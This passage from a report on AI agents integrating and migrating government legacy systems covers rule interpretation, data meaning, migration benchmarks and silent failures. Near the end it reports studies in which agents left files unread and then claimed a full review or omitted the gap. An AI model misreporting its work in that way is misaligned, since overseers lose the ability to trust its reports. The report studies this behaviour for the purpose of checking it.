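An advocate can reply that an agent does not have to rely on any one of these sources, because it can compare the manual, the code and past decisions and report where they disagree. In the heating example, it could run its new rule on 40,000 old cases before the link goes live. Suppose 800 results differ from what the agency paid, and in 750 of those the second adult is receiving a carer's payment. The agent could report this pattern, which a person might need weeks to find, as a probable unwritten exception and search the archive for its origin.

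This is a good reply, and some evidence supports it. Han and colleagues selected 50 cells at random and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to compare Claude Opus 5.5's functions with human-written ones. Claude Code proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Six of the differences were the model's errors. In the seventh, the human code gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specified $200,000. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) supports a similar division of work for the US tax code, in which a language model helps translate the statute into formal rules and a logic program then finds the contradictions more reliably than the model does.

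The method finds only the conflicts that the records contain. If the agency never saved the carer's status, the 800 cases will look like random mistakes. If the manual and the program share an error and staff have followed them, the comparison will show no difference. Mistakes in the records can also distort the comparison. Bae used the company disclosures to test two readings of one sentence in the Korean addendum, and the result was at first almost even, 113 to 104. After an audit corrected about 2% of the labels taken from the reports, the result was 130 to 59.

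Past decisions may also reflect habit. Nine Korean firms consistently reported the status that the less popular reading implies, but eight had copied the relevant sentence word for word from their 2017 reports, written when the addendum still protected them. An agent that treated these reports as deliberate applications of the law would give them too much weight.

### Who can choose between them

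The disputed Korean sentence bars firms covered by the addendum from using the ordinary three-year grace period. The bar could apply only while the addendum protects them, or permanently. The first reading extends their protection from about three years to about six. This matters to the firms and to the public budget because their status brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question. The usual methods of legal interpretation, a practising lawyer and most of the disclosures favour the second reading, but Bae reports the results under both.

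A program has to return an answer for every firm, so it cannot leave the question open. If an agent chooses the more common reading, it settles a point of law for all of them by counting past cases. Common practice is evidence of how people have understood a rule, but an agency can apply a rule wrongly for decades. In the heating example, if the memo was a valid interpretation of "live alone", the code needs the exception. If the head of department had no power to issue the memo, the agency has been paying people who were not entitled, and it must decide whether to stop, ask for the money back or seek a change in the law. The agent cannot settle any of these choices by analysing the data, however well it does so.

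Whoever chooses between readings of a rule needs the legal power to do so, which programmers and suppliers normally lack. Even an official's answer may be provisional. Korean agencies generally follow the interpretations of the Ministry of Government Legislation, but these do not bind the courts. Programmers have long made such choices anyway, often without noticing. Bae cites research on French housing benefits that found many small decisions like these. An agent could make far more of them in an afternoon, or it could stop at each one and send an official the competing readings, the number of people affected and the documents behind each reading.

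## Reading legacy data correctly

After an official has settled what a rule means, a program still has to apply it to the records the agency has. The argument for skipping redesign holds only if an agent can interpret inconsistent data, which depends largely on whether the inconsistency is in the data's format or its meaning.

A format problem is a difference in how two systems write the same fact, such as 140352 and 1952-03-14. An agent can often see the difference and test a conversion on thousands of records. With a problem of meaning, the value looks normal but stands for something other than what the reader assumes. In database migration, as *Specification-Driven Data Architecture Reconstruction* (2026) explains, mapping one column directly to another can keep the formats compatible and still change what the data mean. Here are some invented examples from the population register and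 the systems around it:

| What the agent finds | What it may mean | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Status code K | "In care" until 1998, when the office reused the letter for "student" | The date of the entry and a record of the change |
| Date of birth 1 January 1900 | Nobody knew the date | A count showing far too many people born that day |
| Household size 3 | Adults only before 2005, adults and children since | The old form |
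| Income of 26,000 in one file and 1,000 in another | A year's taxable income and a fortnight's earnings | Both agencies' definitions |
| A resident in the tax file but not in the register | The two agencies apply different legal tests | The two laws |
| Wages from a distant town | A second job, or another person's record | The employer or the person |

An agent could find the placeholder birthday on its own, because the number of records with that date would look odd. It would have much more trouble with household size, since 3 is a plausible value under both definitions.

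### Missing death dates in US Social Security records

In February 2025, President Trump and his adviser Elon Musk claimed that tens of millions of dead people over 100 were receiving Social Security payments. Lee Dudek, the new acting head of the Social Security Administration, contradicted them, CBS News reported in *New Social Security chief refutes claims*. He said the figures were for people with no date of death on their records, who were "not necessarily receiving benefits". The agency repeated the point in March in *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025).

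The Social Security Administration (SSA) created its Numident file from paper forms in the 1970s, and the file has an entry for everyone with a Social Security number. *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), a report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found entries for 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death date. The Census Bureau estimated that only about 86,000 people aged 100 or over were living in the United States. About 44,000 of the 18.9 million were receiving payments, while about 18.4 million had no current payments and no reported earnings in the past 50 years. Most had probably died before electronic death reporting began.

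An empty field therefore meant that nobody had entered a death in this file. Trump and Musk took it to mean that the agency still considered the person alive and was paying them. An agent with access only to the Numident could make the same mistake, but one that also checked the payment records would find the 44,000. There are more living centenarians than that, so most of those payments may well have been correct, though we can't confirm any particular one from this comparison.

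Some of the missing deaths were recorded elsewhere in the agency's own files. About 1.7 million entries belonged to people who had more than one Social Security number and whose deaths staff had recorded under only one. In another 623,000 cases, staff had stopped the payments and noted the death in the payment records without updating the Numident. After an earlier audit, the agency had considered filling the gaps for an estimated $5.5 million to $9.7 million, but decided the benefit was too small. That decision was defensible for its own payments, which since September 2015 have stopped automatically when a recipient passes 115, according to Fortune (2025). It was less helpful to other agencies that use its death data to decide whom to pay.

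The auditors had also misjudged the data once. Their 2015 report counted 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no death date, and nothing about that number looked wrong. Eight years later, they explained in a footnote that they had inadvertently included only records with one of two entry codes, L or D, which marked certain claims from before March 1972. The later audit found 10.9 million people with no death date among those born before 1900 alone.

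Even within the Social Security Administration (SSA), people disagreed about what a placeholder meant. When clerks copied the paper files, they typed X for any missing or illegible digit, so a date of death might read XX/29/1962. The agency treated these dates as invalid and left 198,129 people, including one born in 1873, out of the death file it shares with others. In the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of Numident Death Information* (2024), auditors objected that an X shows only that a clerk could not read part of the date, not that the person might be alive.

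The agency left out another 168,970 people because each had the same first name as a relative receiving survivors' benefits, and it feared that the recorded death might be someone else's. In one case, a man had died in 1962 and his son, who shared his first name, had received survivors' benefits until 1972. The auditors pointed out that the agency must have confirmed the father's death before it paid the son. The agency and the auditors had the same records and the same knowledge of the system but disagreed about what to do.

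The agency has since filled in 17 million missing dates of death, according to an October 2026 announcement described in Texas Border Business' *Social Security Administration Corrects Millions of Records in Major Database Cleanup* (2026). Recording a living person as dead is a rarer mistake but does more harm, because it stops that person's benefits. In 2025 the agency did this to 12,504 people, or 0.22% of the deaths it processed, according to an inspector general's audit covered in IBTimes UK's *Legally Dead and Cut Off*. An AI agent that fills empty fields with its best guess would need a much lower error rate for deaths than for postcodes, for example.

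### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of a program using a correct number for the wrong purpose. Benefit payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a whole year. From 2015, the government compared the two to look for past overpayments, relying heavily on income averaging, which spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights. No AI agent was involved. People chose the method, and the calculation was simple division.

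Suppose Daniel, an invented person, earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he receives benefits and correctly reports that he has earned nothing. The tax office records his income for the year as 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000. Averaging turns this into

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight. Daniel now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was on benefits.

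The false debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as earnings rise. Take a simplified rule, with invented rates: the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the first A$150 of earnings makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. For earnings *y* above A$150, the benefit is

*B*(*y*) = 600 − 0.5(*y* − 150)

and never less than zero. Daniel earned nothing, so he was entitled to A$600. At the averaged A$1,000 he would have been entitled to only A$175. The calculation shows an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, when he owes nothing.

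Ordinary checks would not catch this. The tax record belongs to the right person, both fields contain income in dollars, and the 26 averaged amounts add up exactly to the tax office's total. But no model can work out from the total alone when Daniel earned the money. A careful agent might notice that his reports of zero income conflict with the average and ask for payslips, but a less careful one might itself write the code that divides the total by 26, because that is an easy way to make an annual file comparable with a fortnightly one.

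The method was especially unsuitable for people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported when the findings came out. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a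 A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

By the end of 2016 the public was heavily criticising the scheme, but the government kept it for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. An agent that flagged the flaw in averaging would have helped only if someone with authority had acted on the warning.

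### How agents do on realistic data

Recent tests suggest that agents have become good at moving data but are less reliable at turning it into what people need. Some of the best evidence comes from *ELT-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on 100 data pipelines. These programs collect data from several sources, load it into one database and transform it into new tables. The best agent loaded the data correctly for 57% of the pipelines but got only 3.9% of the final tables right.

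In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent loaded the data correctly in 96% of the jobs, but only 22.66% of the 203 tables were right. They then checked all 660 wrong columns in the tables the agent had produced and found that errors in the test caused a third of them. After they corrected the test, the score rose to 32.51%. The measure is strict, because one wrong column makes a whole table wrong, and newer models would probably do better. The agent's own mistakes were mostly faulty logic or bad joins, the operations that combine two tables. A common mistake was to drop every row that had no match in the other table, which in a benefits system could remove every resident who has no tax record.

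The test itself also had faults. In one column, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441 and the answer key had 4.41, which is the same rate as a percentage. Another column was described as a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", which is ambiguous because a season runs across two calendar years. For 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the description produced the official answer. Three engineers then wrote their own queries for those columns, and on average any two of them agreed on only 57.8%. When the people who know the data cannot agree on what a column should contain, someone has to choose the correct answer before an agent can find it.

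Inconsistent data formats can also be difficult for AI agents. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents, then introduced the problems those companies described into public datasets. A book's ID might be bid_123 in one database and bref_123 in another, and an amount might appear as "1.5M" or be spelled out in words. On 104 questions that each needed at least two databases, GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. On the questions about US federal spending data, the three models scored between 34% and 50%.

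Most of the wrong answers came from agents that had found the right data but planned the calculation badly or made a mistake in the code. One agent searched medical records for "MALE" and also matched every "FEMALE". In the spending data, errors like those from scanning had changed some contract numbers, for example by turning a 0 into an O. Agents given no warning note made fewer checks, missed the errors and gave wrong answers. All the questions only required reading data, so a wrong answer changed no records.

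Older tests can give a more favourable impression. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known set of database questions, has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%, but an audit found errors in 62.8% of the test's published answers. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Argo-Bench* by simulating a New York food delivery company, so they knew the truth about every order. They gave 14 models 210 tasks in a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them. Many tasks involved forecasting or budgeting, which integration code rarely requires. On dashboard tasks, which are closer to integration work, Opus averaged 84.6 points out of 100. Across all the models, however, 66.9% of the dashboard tables with the right structure scored zero for their values.

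One dashboard had to show how members and non-members responded to a discount offer. A member whose card was declined lost the benefits after seven days, but the contract stayed on record for weeks afterwards. In 24 failed runs, the models inferred membership from the contract dates, and seven of those runs got every other figure right to within a few dollars. The only three models that succeeded rebuilt membership from the billing history and checked it against orders on which the company had applied a member's benefit. An agency could require the same kind of check, provided that another table records what really happened.

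The simulated database was also cleaner than a real one. Tomitsuka and colleagues left out obsolete tables and contradictory figures because including them would have made the right answer depend on undocumented conventions. The consultants who helped design the database called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Reading a legacy agency's data depends heavily on such conventions, so the results probably overstate how well the same models would read it.

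Integration also involves schema matching, or deciding which field in one system corresponds to which field in another. In *ConStruM* (2026), a system using GPT-4.1 matched hospital data to a common medical format. It chose correctly in 61.9% of 155 decisions for one source and 68.4% of 38 decisions for another. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current models may do considerably better.

A larger model may not be the best remedy, however. Monka, Anantharam and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models*, worked on matching vehicle records at Bosch, where one system may give an engine size as 1000 cc and another as 1.0 litre. They built an artificial test in which the most similar-looking candidate was wrong. They scored it by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of proposed matches that are right, with recall *R*, the share of right matches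 found:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A small model scored at most 0.32 without rules and 0.66 when fixed rules first removed candidates with incompatible units or identifiers. Larger models without the rules still proposed mostly invalid matches. The method averaged 0.70 on seven real datasets, which is useful for suggesting matches to an expert but too low for updating pension records without review. The rules could also cause errors. Sometimes a code in one catalogue happened to equal an unrelated code in the other, and the rule then left only the wrong vehicles as candidates.

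### Publishing what the fields mean

Agencies could respond by publishing what their data mean in a form that software can read. Liivak (2026) argues in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible* that a tax authority and an election commission can define "resident" differently if each writes down its definition and links it to the other's. Stamp (2025) asks for more in *Building on the Right Layer*, where the highest of five levels of readiness requires shared standards and meanings across departments, whereas most organisations have barely finished cataloguing what they hold. Liivak and Stamp both work for companies that sell technology services to governments, so they have an interest in this advice.

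The evidence on how much descriptions help is mixed. In *LLMATCH* (2025), field descriptions and information about how tables connect improved matching. But when Ma and colleagues removed both the database descriptions and the notes about damaged data, accuracy fell by only two to five percentage points. In one group of tasks, Tomitsuka and colleagues told the models what the company's courier bonuses were for and that the data contained a useful experiment, and the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7. The results probably differ because agents can work out table names and formats by looking, but are helped a lot by facts they would not have thought to look for. For the register, the note that K changed its meaning in 1998 would help more than a long list of field lengths.

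Publishing existing definitions leaves the agency's forms, codes and rules unchanged, so it is not process redesign. Adopting Stamp's shared standards would be, because it changes the data standards. Writing the definitions down will also show where documentation is not enough, because a definition cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded, as with the register's code M. A note on Daniel's tax record could warn that it does not show when he earned the money, but only payslips or new reports from employers could supply the dates.

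## Error rates when agents write or migrate legacy code

Published success rates from 2026 for agents that write or migrate legacy code range from under 10% to 98%, largely because researchers count different things and set tasks of very different difficulty.

Most of the studies concern migration, which means rewriting an old program in a newer language without changing its behavior. Integration code is usually a smaller job, but it depends on the same details, such as field lengths and conditions buried in old code, so the migration results are useful but indirect evidence about it.

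### What the percentages count

The least demanding measure is whether the code compiles, meaning that a computer can turn it into a program that runs, but this shows very little about whether the program is correct. Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?* reports that in COBOLEval, a 2024 test, the model Code Llama 34B wrote code that compiled 79% of the time and was correct 2% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* explains that a solution to any of the 146 problems counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, about six on average.

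Behavioural equivalence is a higher standard. It requires new code to give the same outputs as the old code for the same inputs, including rare ones. Tests can only estimate this, because they cover only some inputs. Equivalent code can still be so badly organised that its maintainers would refuse it. None of the studies below measured whether the records are correct once the program is in use, which is what matters most to a claimant.

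Suppose an agent writes the nightly link between the population register and the benefits system. The link has 20 rules, and the agent gets only the century rule wrong. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| What someone counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Programs that run | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Correct records on the first night | 997 of 1,000 (99.7%) |
| Tests passed | 198 of 200 (99%) |
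| Rules that match the intended behaviour | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Programs that pass every test | 0 of 1 (0%) |

All five figures describe the same mistake, which costs three elderly residents their allowance.

Whether a maintainer would accept the code is a separate question. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that scores an agent's code against a weighted list of requirements and gives zero if the code fails any requirement marked as essential. Cognition, which developed the benchmark, reports a simple pass rate separately. Scores can depend heavily on the criteria used. On Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* for Java upgrades, the same agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 72% under "minimal" criteria, which let a program keep its old external libraries where possible, and 34% under "maximal" criteria.

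### Twelve features of a shopping-centre system

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, tested an agent on a real business system written in Visual Basic 6, a language that Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Shopping centres have used the system for more than twenty years. From two of its modules, one for measuring water and energy use and one for purchasing, the researchers chose 12 features totalling about 36,000 lines of code.

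Alves, who maintains the system, first reviewed the old code by hand and listed 160 rules and 171 database operations. For each feature, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, received the old files, written instructions and a template for the new program in C#. It could revise its work any number of times, but nobody gave it feedback. Alves then ran both versions, compared the resulting database contents and checked each rule.

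The new code reproduced 231 of the 331 items, or 70%. The rate was 92% for simple features, such as keeping a list of colours, 81% for medium ones and 47% for the two most complex. The average across the 12 features was higher, at 80%, because it gives small features the same weight as the two large ones, where the agent did worst. Only one feature matched the original completely, so a supplier could truthfully report a success rate of 70%, 80% or 8%.

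In 94 of the 100 failures, the new program lacked something from the old one, and most of the missing code was in files the agent had received. The agent did best where programmers had kept a feature's rules together and worst where they had scattered them through the code for screen forms. For example, it left out a filter that hid invalid entries from the list of brands, because the filter was in the form that loaded the list.

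Some of the omissions would be serious in a benefits system. One old feature checked whether a record existed, then updated it or created a new one. The agent's version skipped the check and always created a new record, which produced duplicates. Another feature emailed managers for approval and held each purchase request until they replied, but the new version sent no email.

The study covers one company's system, with one attempt per feature, and uses a model that newer ones have surpassed. Alves also judged the results, although a second engineer who rechecked the 160 rules agreed on 149 of them. Feedback would probably have raised the scores, since it significantly improved equivalence in earlier work that the researchers cite. All 12 migrations took about an hour and cost $50, which leaves plenty of room in a budget for correction and review.

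The most encouraging result for integration code is that all 35 database operations in the simple features were correct. A link that copies a few fields is more like those features than like a 12,000-line purchasing workflow. But whoever builds the link may still have to search the whole old program for a condition that affects one of those fields.

### Fixed and model-controlled workflows

Claude Code decided how to carry out each migration. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, tested whether that freedom helps. In their fixed workflow, the model only writes the code, and ordinary software applies, validates and tests it in the same order every time. In the model-controlled workflow, the model also chooses the tools, the order of the steps, when to retry and when to stop. Both workflows used the same models, prompts,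 tools and COBOL programs. Both are build-time uses, because the result is a finished program.

The programs came from a suite of 382 that test whether a system follows the 1985 COBOL standard. Lwin and Kumar used each model to translate each program several times. The table shows their results in percent. "Weak runs" means the 5th percentile of the share of tests passed.

| Model | Workflow | Average share of tests passed | Runs that passed every test | Share passed in weak runs |
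|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6 | 90.2 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model-controlled | 96.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9 | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model-controlled | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 96.1 | 87.2 | 95.1 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model-controlled | 95.8 | 90.6 | 94.1 |

The fixed and model-controlled workflows had almost the same average correctness. The fixed workflow was steadier, but its advantage in the weak runs was a percentage point or less. With all three models, the model-controlled workflow more often produced a program that passed every test, which may matter more to an agency that can discard failed attempts.

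Cost is the better argument for the fixed workflow. The workflow used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, and in the most expensive category a successful translation cost about $40, compared with more than $140 under the model-controlled approach. An agency could run three fixed-workflow attempts for the price of one model-controlled attempt, which would more than close the gap if the attempts failed for different reasons.

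The small differences in the table deserve some caution. In the printed totals, the Python programs from the fixed workflow passed 9,006 of the suite's tests and the COBOL originals passed 8,886. A translation that passes a test the original fails is not strictly equivalent to it. For the Python programs, the counts for the separate parts of the suite also don't add up to the printed totals. Lwin and Kumar warn that the suite leaves out the job schedules, transaction systems and databases around a real COBOL program, so real migrations may go worse. Lwin is affiliated with both Bucknell University and Astrio, a San Francisco company.

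### Finding a rule and failing to code it

*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) divides a migration among four agents. The first lists the business rules in the old program. The second arranges them in a graph of operations, with the conditions that must hold before and after each one. The third writes Python code from the graph, and the fourth tests the code and sends failures back for up to three rounds of correction.

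The researchers wrote eight programs of 195 to 310 lines for the experiment, seven about telecommunications and one about banking. Many of the rules were only implicit in the code. In one program, for instance, the only order a suspended account could place was to disconnect the service.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the resulting code passed an average of 23.0% of the tests, compared with 12.4% when the same model was given a single prompt. The graphs contained 92% of the rules the researchers had listed, so the model usually found the rules but failed to turn them into working code. In the shopping-centre system, by contrast, the agent mostly overlooked things. The length of the programs may explain the difference, since a rule is harder to miss in 250 lines than in 12,000.

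The average was 23.8% without the correction rounds and slightly worse with them. Corrections raised the scores of three programs from zero to between 25% and 53%, but in the program for billing disputes, fixing two rules broke seven others and the score fell from 76% to 12%.

These results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Ahmed and Galib also tried GPT-5.3-codex, a much stronger programming model, and it scored 7.8% with the four agents and 16.0% with a single prompt. It did worse than a small general model on these short programs, so the scores probably depend on something besides programming skill. GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests, and five of the study's zero scores came from output that could not run because it was prose or used an incompatible version of a library.

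### Results from stronger models

In October 2026, OpenAI published much higher success rates for migrating COBOL programs to five modern languages. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 97.9% of the time at high reasoning effort and 86.6% at low effort, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 5.4% of the time at low effort. A migration counted as successful only if it passed every hidden test and its observable results were identical to the original's, according to Playtech's *GPT-6.1 Sol face un salt uriaș în programare*.

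OpenAI designed the test itself, and Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) notes that the result does not guarantee the same performance on a bank's systems. OpenAI warns that a new program may round an amount where the old one cut off the extra digits. For example, 10.129 becomes 10.13 when rounded but 10.12 when cut off, and neither program reports an error. OpenAI also says production use still requires expert review and testing against the system's own rules and dependencies.

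The same model did less well on a test by an outside company, Vals AI. *Code Migration* (2026) had models rewrite 40 programs, ten of them in COBOL, and ran hidden tests on the results. A separate check gave zero to any submission that merely wrapped the original program or hard-coded the expected answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, passing 69.8% of the tests on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol came fifth with 65.1%.

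The COBOL programs make up a quarter of the overall score, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 63.5% on the other programs, so its COBOL average must have been about

(65.1 − 0.75 × 63.5) / 0.25 ≈ 70%

In OpenAI's evaluation, this model passed every test on 97.9% of the migrations. In Vals AI's evaluation, it passed about 70% of the tests on COBOL programs that involve file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data. The two evaluations may have used different settings, but the gap is probably mainly due to the difficulty of the programs. An agency whose systems resemble the Vals AI programs would get too favourable an impression from OpenAI's result alone.

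Models rarely passed every test on the programs in modern languages. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of 120 migrations, but only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any migration, and it did so on six. That part of the analysis doesn't mention the two highest-ranked models and may have been written before their results came in. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests, so faults in the old tests may have caused some of the failures. The company also had a reviewer rate the code's readability, documentation, structure and style, and the models that passed the most tests did not always get the highest ratings.

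Benchmark results go out of date quickly. In April 2026, the best agent in Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026), which covers COBOL, Fortran and other old languages, completed 42.5% of the tasks. That agent used GPT-5.3 Codex, which newer models have since replaced.

### Integration work without a benchmark

No public benchmark covers government integration work, in which an agent connects an agency's old system to a newer one while dealing with real codes, incomplete manuals and unwritten exceptions. Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026), in *Legacy-Bench*, note that the major coding benchmarks use modern Python and JavaScript. IBM's ScarfBench benchmark tests whether a migrated application works as a whole, which is closer to what an agency needs, but it covers only moves between modern Java frameworks.

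One reason for the gap is that organisations seldom publish the code on their mainframes, the large central computers that still run much COBOL. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) tries to get around this by having agents write COBOL and then degrade it until it resembles code that has been in service for decades. Artificial ageing can reproduce tangled code but is less likely to reproduce unwritten exceptions such as the one for live-in carers.

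In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), a study of a model trained specially for COBOL, experienced COBOL developers found the model useful for modernisation but considered human oversight and knowledge of the surrounding system essential. No published study seems to compare the tests that agents pass on government code with what the agency's own programmers would accept.

An agency could build a small benchmark from its past integration work. If its programmers have written 30 links by hand, the agency can give an agent the documents they had, run the agent's code on old files and compare the results with those from the handwritten links. This would cost far less than a failed project and would test the agent on the agency's own codes and exceptions.

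### Errors over many steps

To build even a simple link, an agent may go through dozens of steps, such as finding a field in the manual, writing a conversion and testing it. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

If a job has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the probability *P* of a job with no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly four jobs in ten contain at least one error. For *P* to reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

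Checking and retrying can improve these odds a great deal. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of the failed steps and never rejects correct work, and the agent tries each caught step once more. The probability that a step ends correctly is then

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*

If the check catches 90% of the failures, all 50 steps succeed about 95% of the time, compared with 78% if it catches half. Good tests can therefore help as much as a far better model would.

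The improvement depends on whether the check can detect the error. Cognition (2026), which sells a coding agent, argues that agents can't follow their usual cycle of writing, running and correcting code with COBOL, because they work on Linux machines and the programs need a mainframe. This holds for programs that depend on a mainframe's job schedules, databases and file systems, which an agent can read but can't run to see whether the new code behaves the same way. It doesn't hold for all COBOL, since COBOLEval used a free compiler that runs on ordinary computers.

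Retrying also helps less when the second attempt repeats the first mistake. An agent that has misread the manual will probably misread it again, and tests it wrote from the same manual will pass the incorrect code. A retry can also damage code that already worked, as happened to the billing program in the AgentModernize study.

The formula can also underestimate how many jobs are entirely correct, because errors with a common cause tend to occur together. If every failure comes from a single misreading that affects every step of one job in 100, each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 99 jobs in 100 are entirely correct.

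### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most of the percentages above describe an average attempt. Researchers also measure whether a model succeeds at least once in several tries, or every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. At 90% per try, four tries almost always include a success, but all four succeed only 66% of the time.

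In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

These percentages do not apply to programming, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. They also did not test agents. The result does show that a model can look almost perfect on single tries and still be unreliable on simple tasks.

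An agency would want to know whether an agent fails on the same jobs every time or on different ones. For example, two agents might each succeed in 90% of attempts at 100 jobs, but the first always completes the same 90 and never the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance on every job. Running the second agent several times and comparing the results will expose most of its errors, because the attempts will disagree. The first agent's attempts may agree on the same wrong answer, so the agency has to find the ten difficult jobs and give them to people.

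AgentModernize's code for one telecommunications program varied widely in quality between trials. Without correction rounds, it passed an average of 27.8% of 12 tests over three trials, with a standard deviation of 48.1 percentage points. Those figures are only possible if it passed ten tests in one trial and none in the other two, even though Ahmed and Galib had set the model to minimize randomness. A single trial would therefore have shown a pass rate of either 83% or zero.

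In build-time use, an agency needs only one good program, so it can have the agent make several attempts if its tests can identify the right one. In run-time use, the agent has to be right about every record. If it handles a thousand records a night and is right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would finish a night without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

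## Silent failures and how they are found

A silent failure is a wrong result that looks normal and triggers no error message. When the register link records a resident's birth in the wrong century, the program finishes on time, the log shows a successful run and the benefits system holds a valid date. The agency may learn of the mistake only when the resident asks about a missing allowance.

A crash is easier to deal with than a silent failure because the program stops and somebody has to restart it. In a visible refusal, the program reports that it cannot handle a case, as when the link passes status code M to a clerk. A hallucination, which is a statement that a model produces without any basis in its sources, becomes a silent failure if nobody checks it. But many silent failures involve no invention. The wrong century rule, for example, is an ordinary programming mistake.

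Deception also requires a purpose. *DecepEval* (2026) defines it as an agent misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of its objectives. A government agency usually can't establish an agent's purpose, and for most checks it doesn't need to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, in which an agent overclaims if its final report describes work that its log shows it did not do.

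### How a wrong result comes to look normal

Truncated input is one cause of silent failures. Programs often cut a document short to fit a model's input limit or to save money, and an answer based on the first five pages has the same form as one based on all fifty. Agents also skip material they could have read. Smyth and colleagues gave agents running 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with files that fitted within every model's limit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the gap.

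When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% when they opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, so the rates may be lower for a short manual. An agency can still apply the same check by comparing the agent's report with the log of files it opened.

Another cause is code that catches an error and substitutes a default value. Here is an invented function for the heating supplement's rule about living alone:

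```
def adults_at(address):
    try:
        return register.count_adults(address)
    except ConnectionError:
        return 1
```

If the register is down on Tuesday night, every address appears to have one adult, and the program approves the supplement for everyone over 67. It would be safer to stop the run or send the cases to a clerk.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, searched for patterns like this in 955 AI-attributed code files and 955 similar human-written ones. The AI-attributed files averaged 0.435 serious findings per file, against 0.242 for the human-written files. Parris suggests that training may reward code that keeps running over code that stops with an error, but did not test that explanation. The comparison also depends on a scanner that Parris built, and some of the flagged code may have been intentional.

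A partial write leaves one record changed and a related one unchanged. A transaction prevents this within one database but usually not across two. Suppose the integration code updates Anna Mueller's address in the benefits system and loses its connection before updating the separate payment system. Both systems hold a valid address, but her letters go to the new one and her cheques to the old one. A second run may not repair this if the code finds the new address in the benefits system and treats the record as finished.

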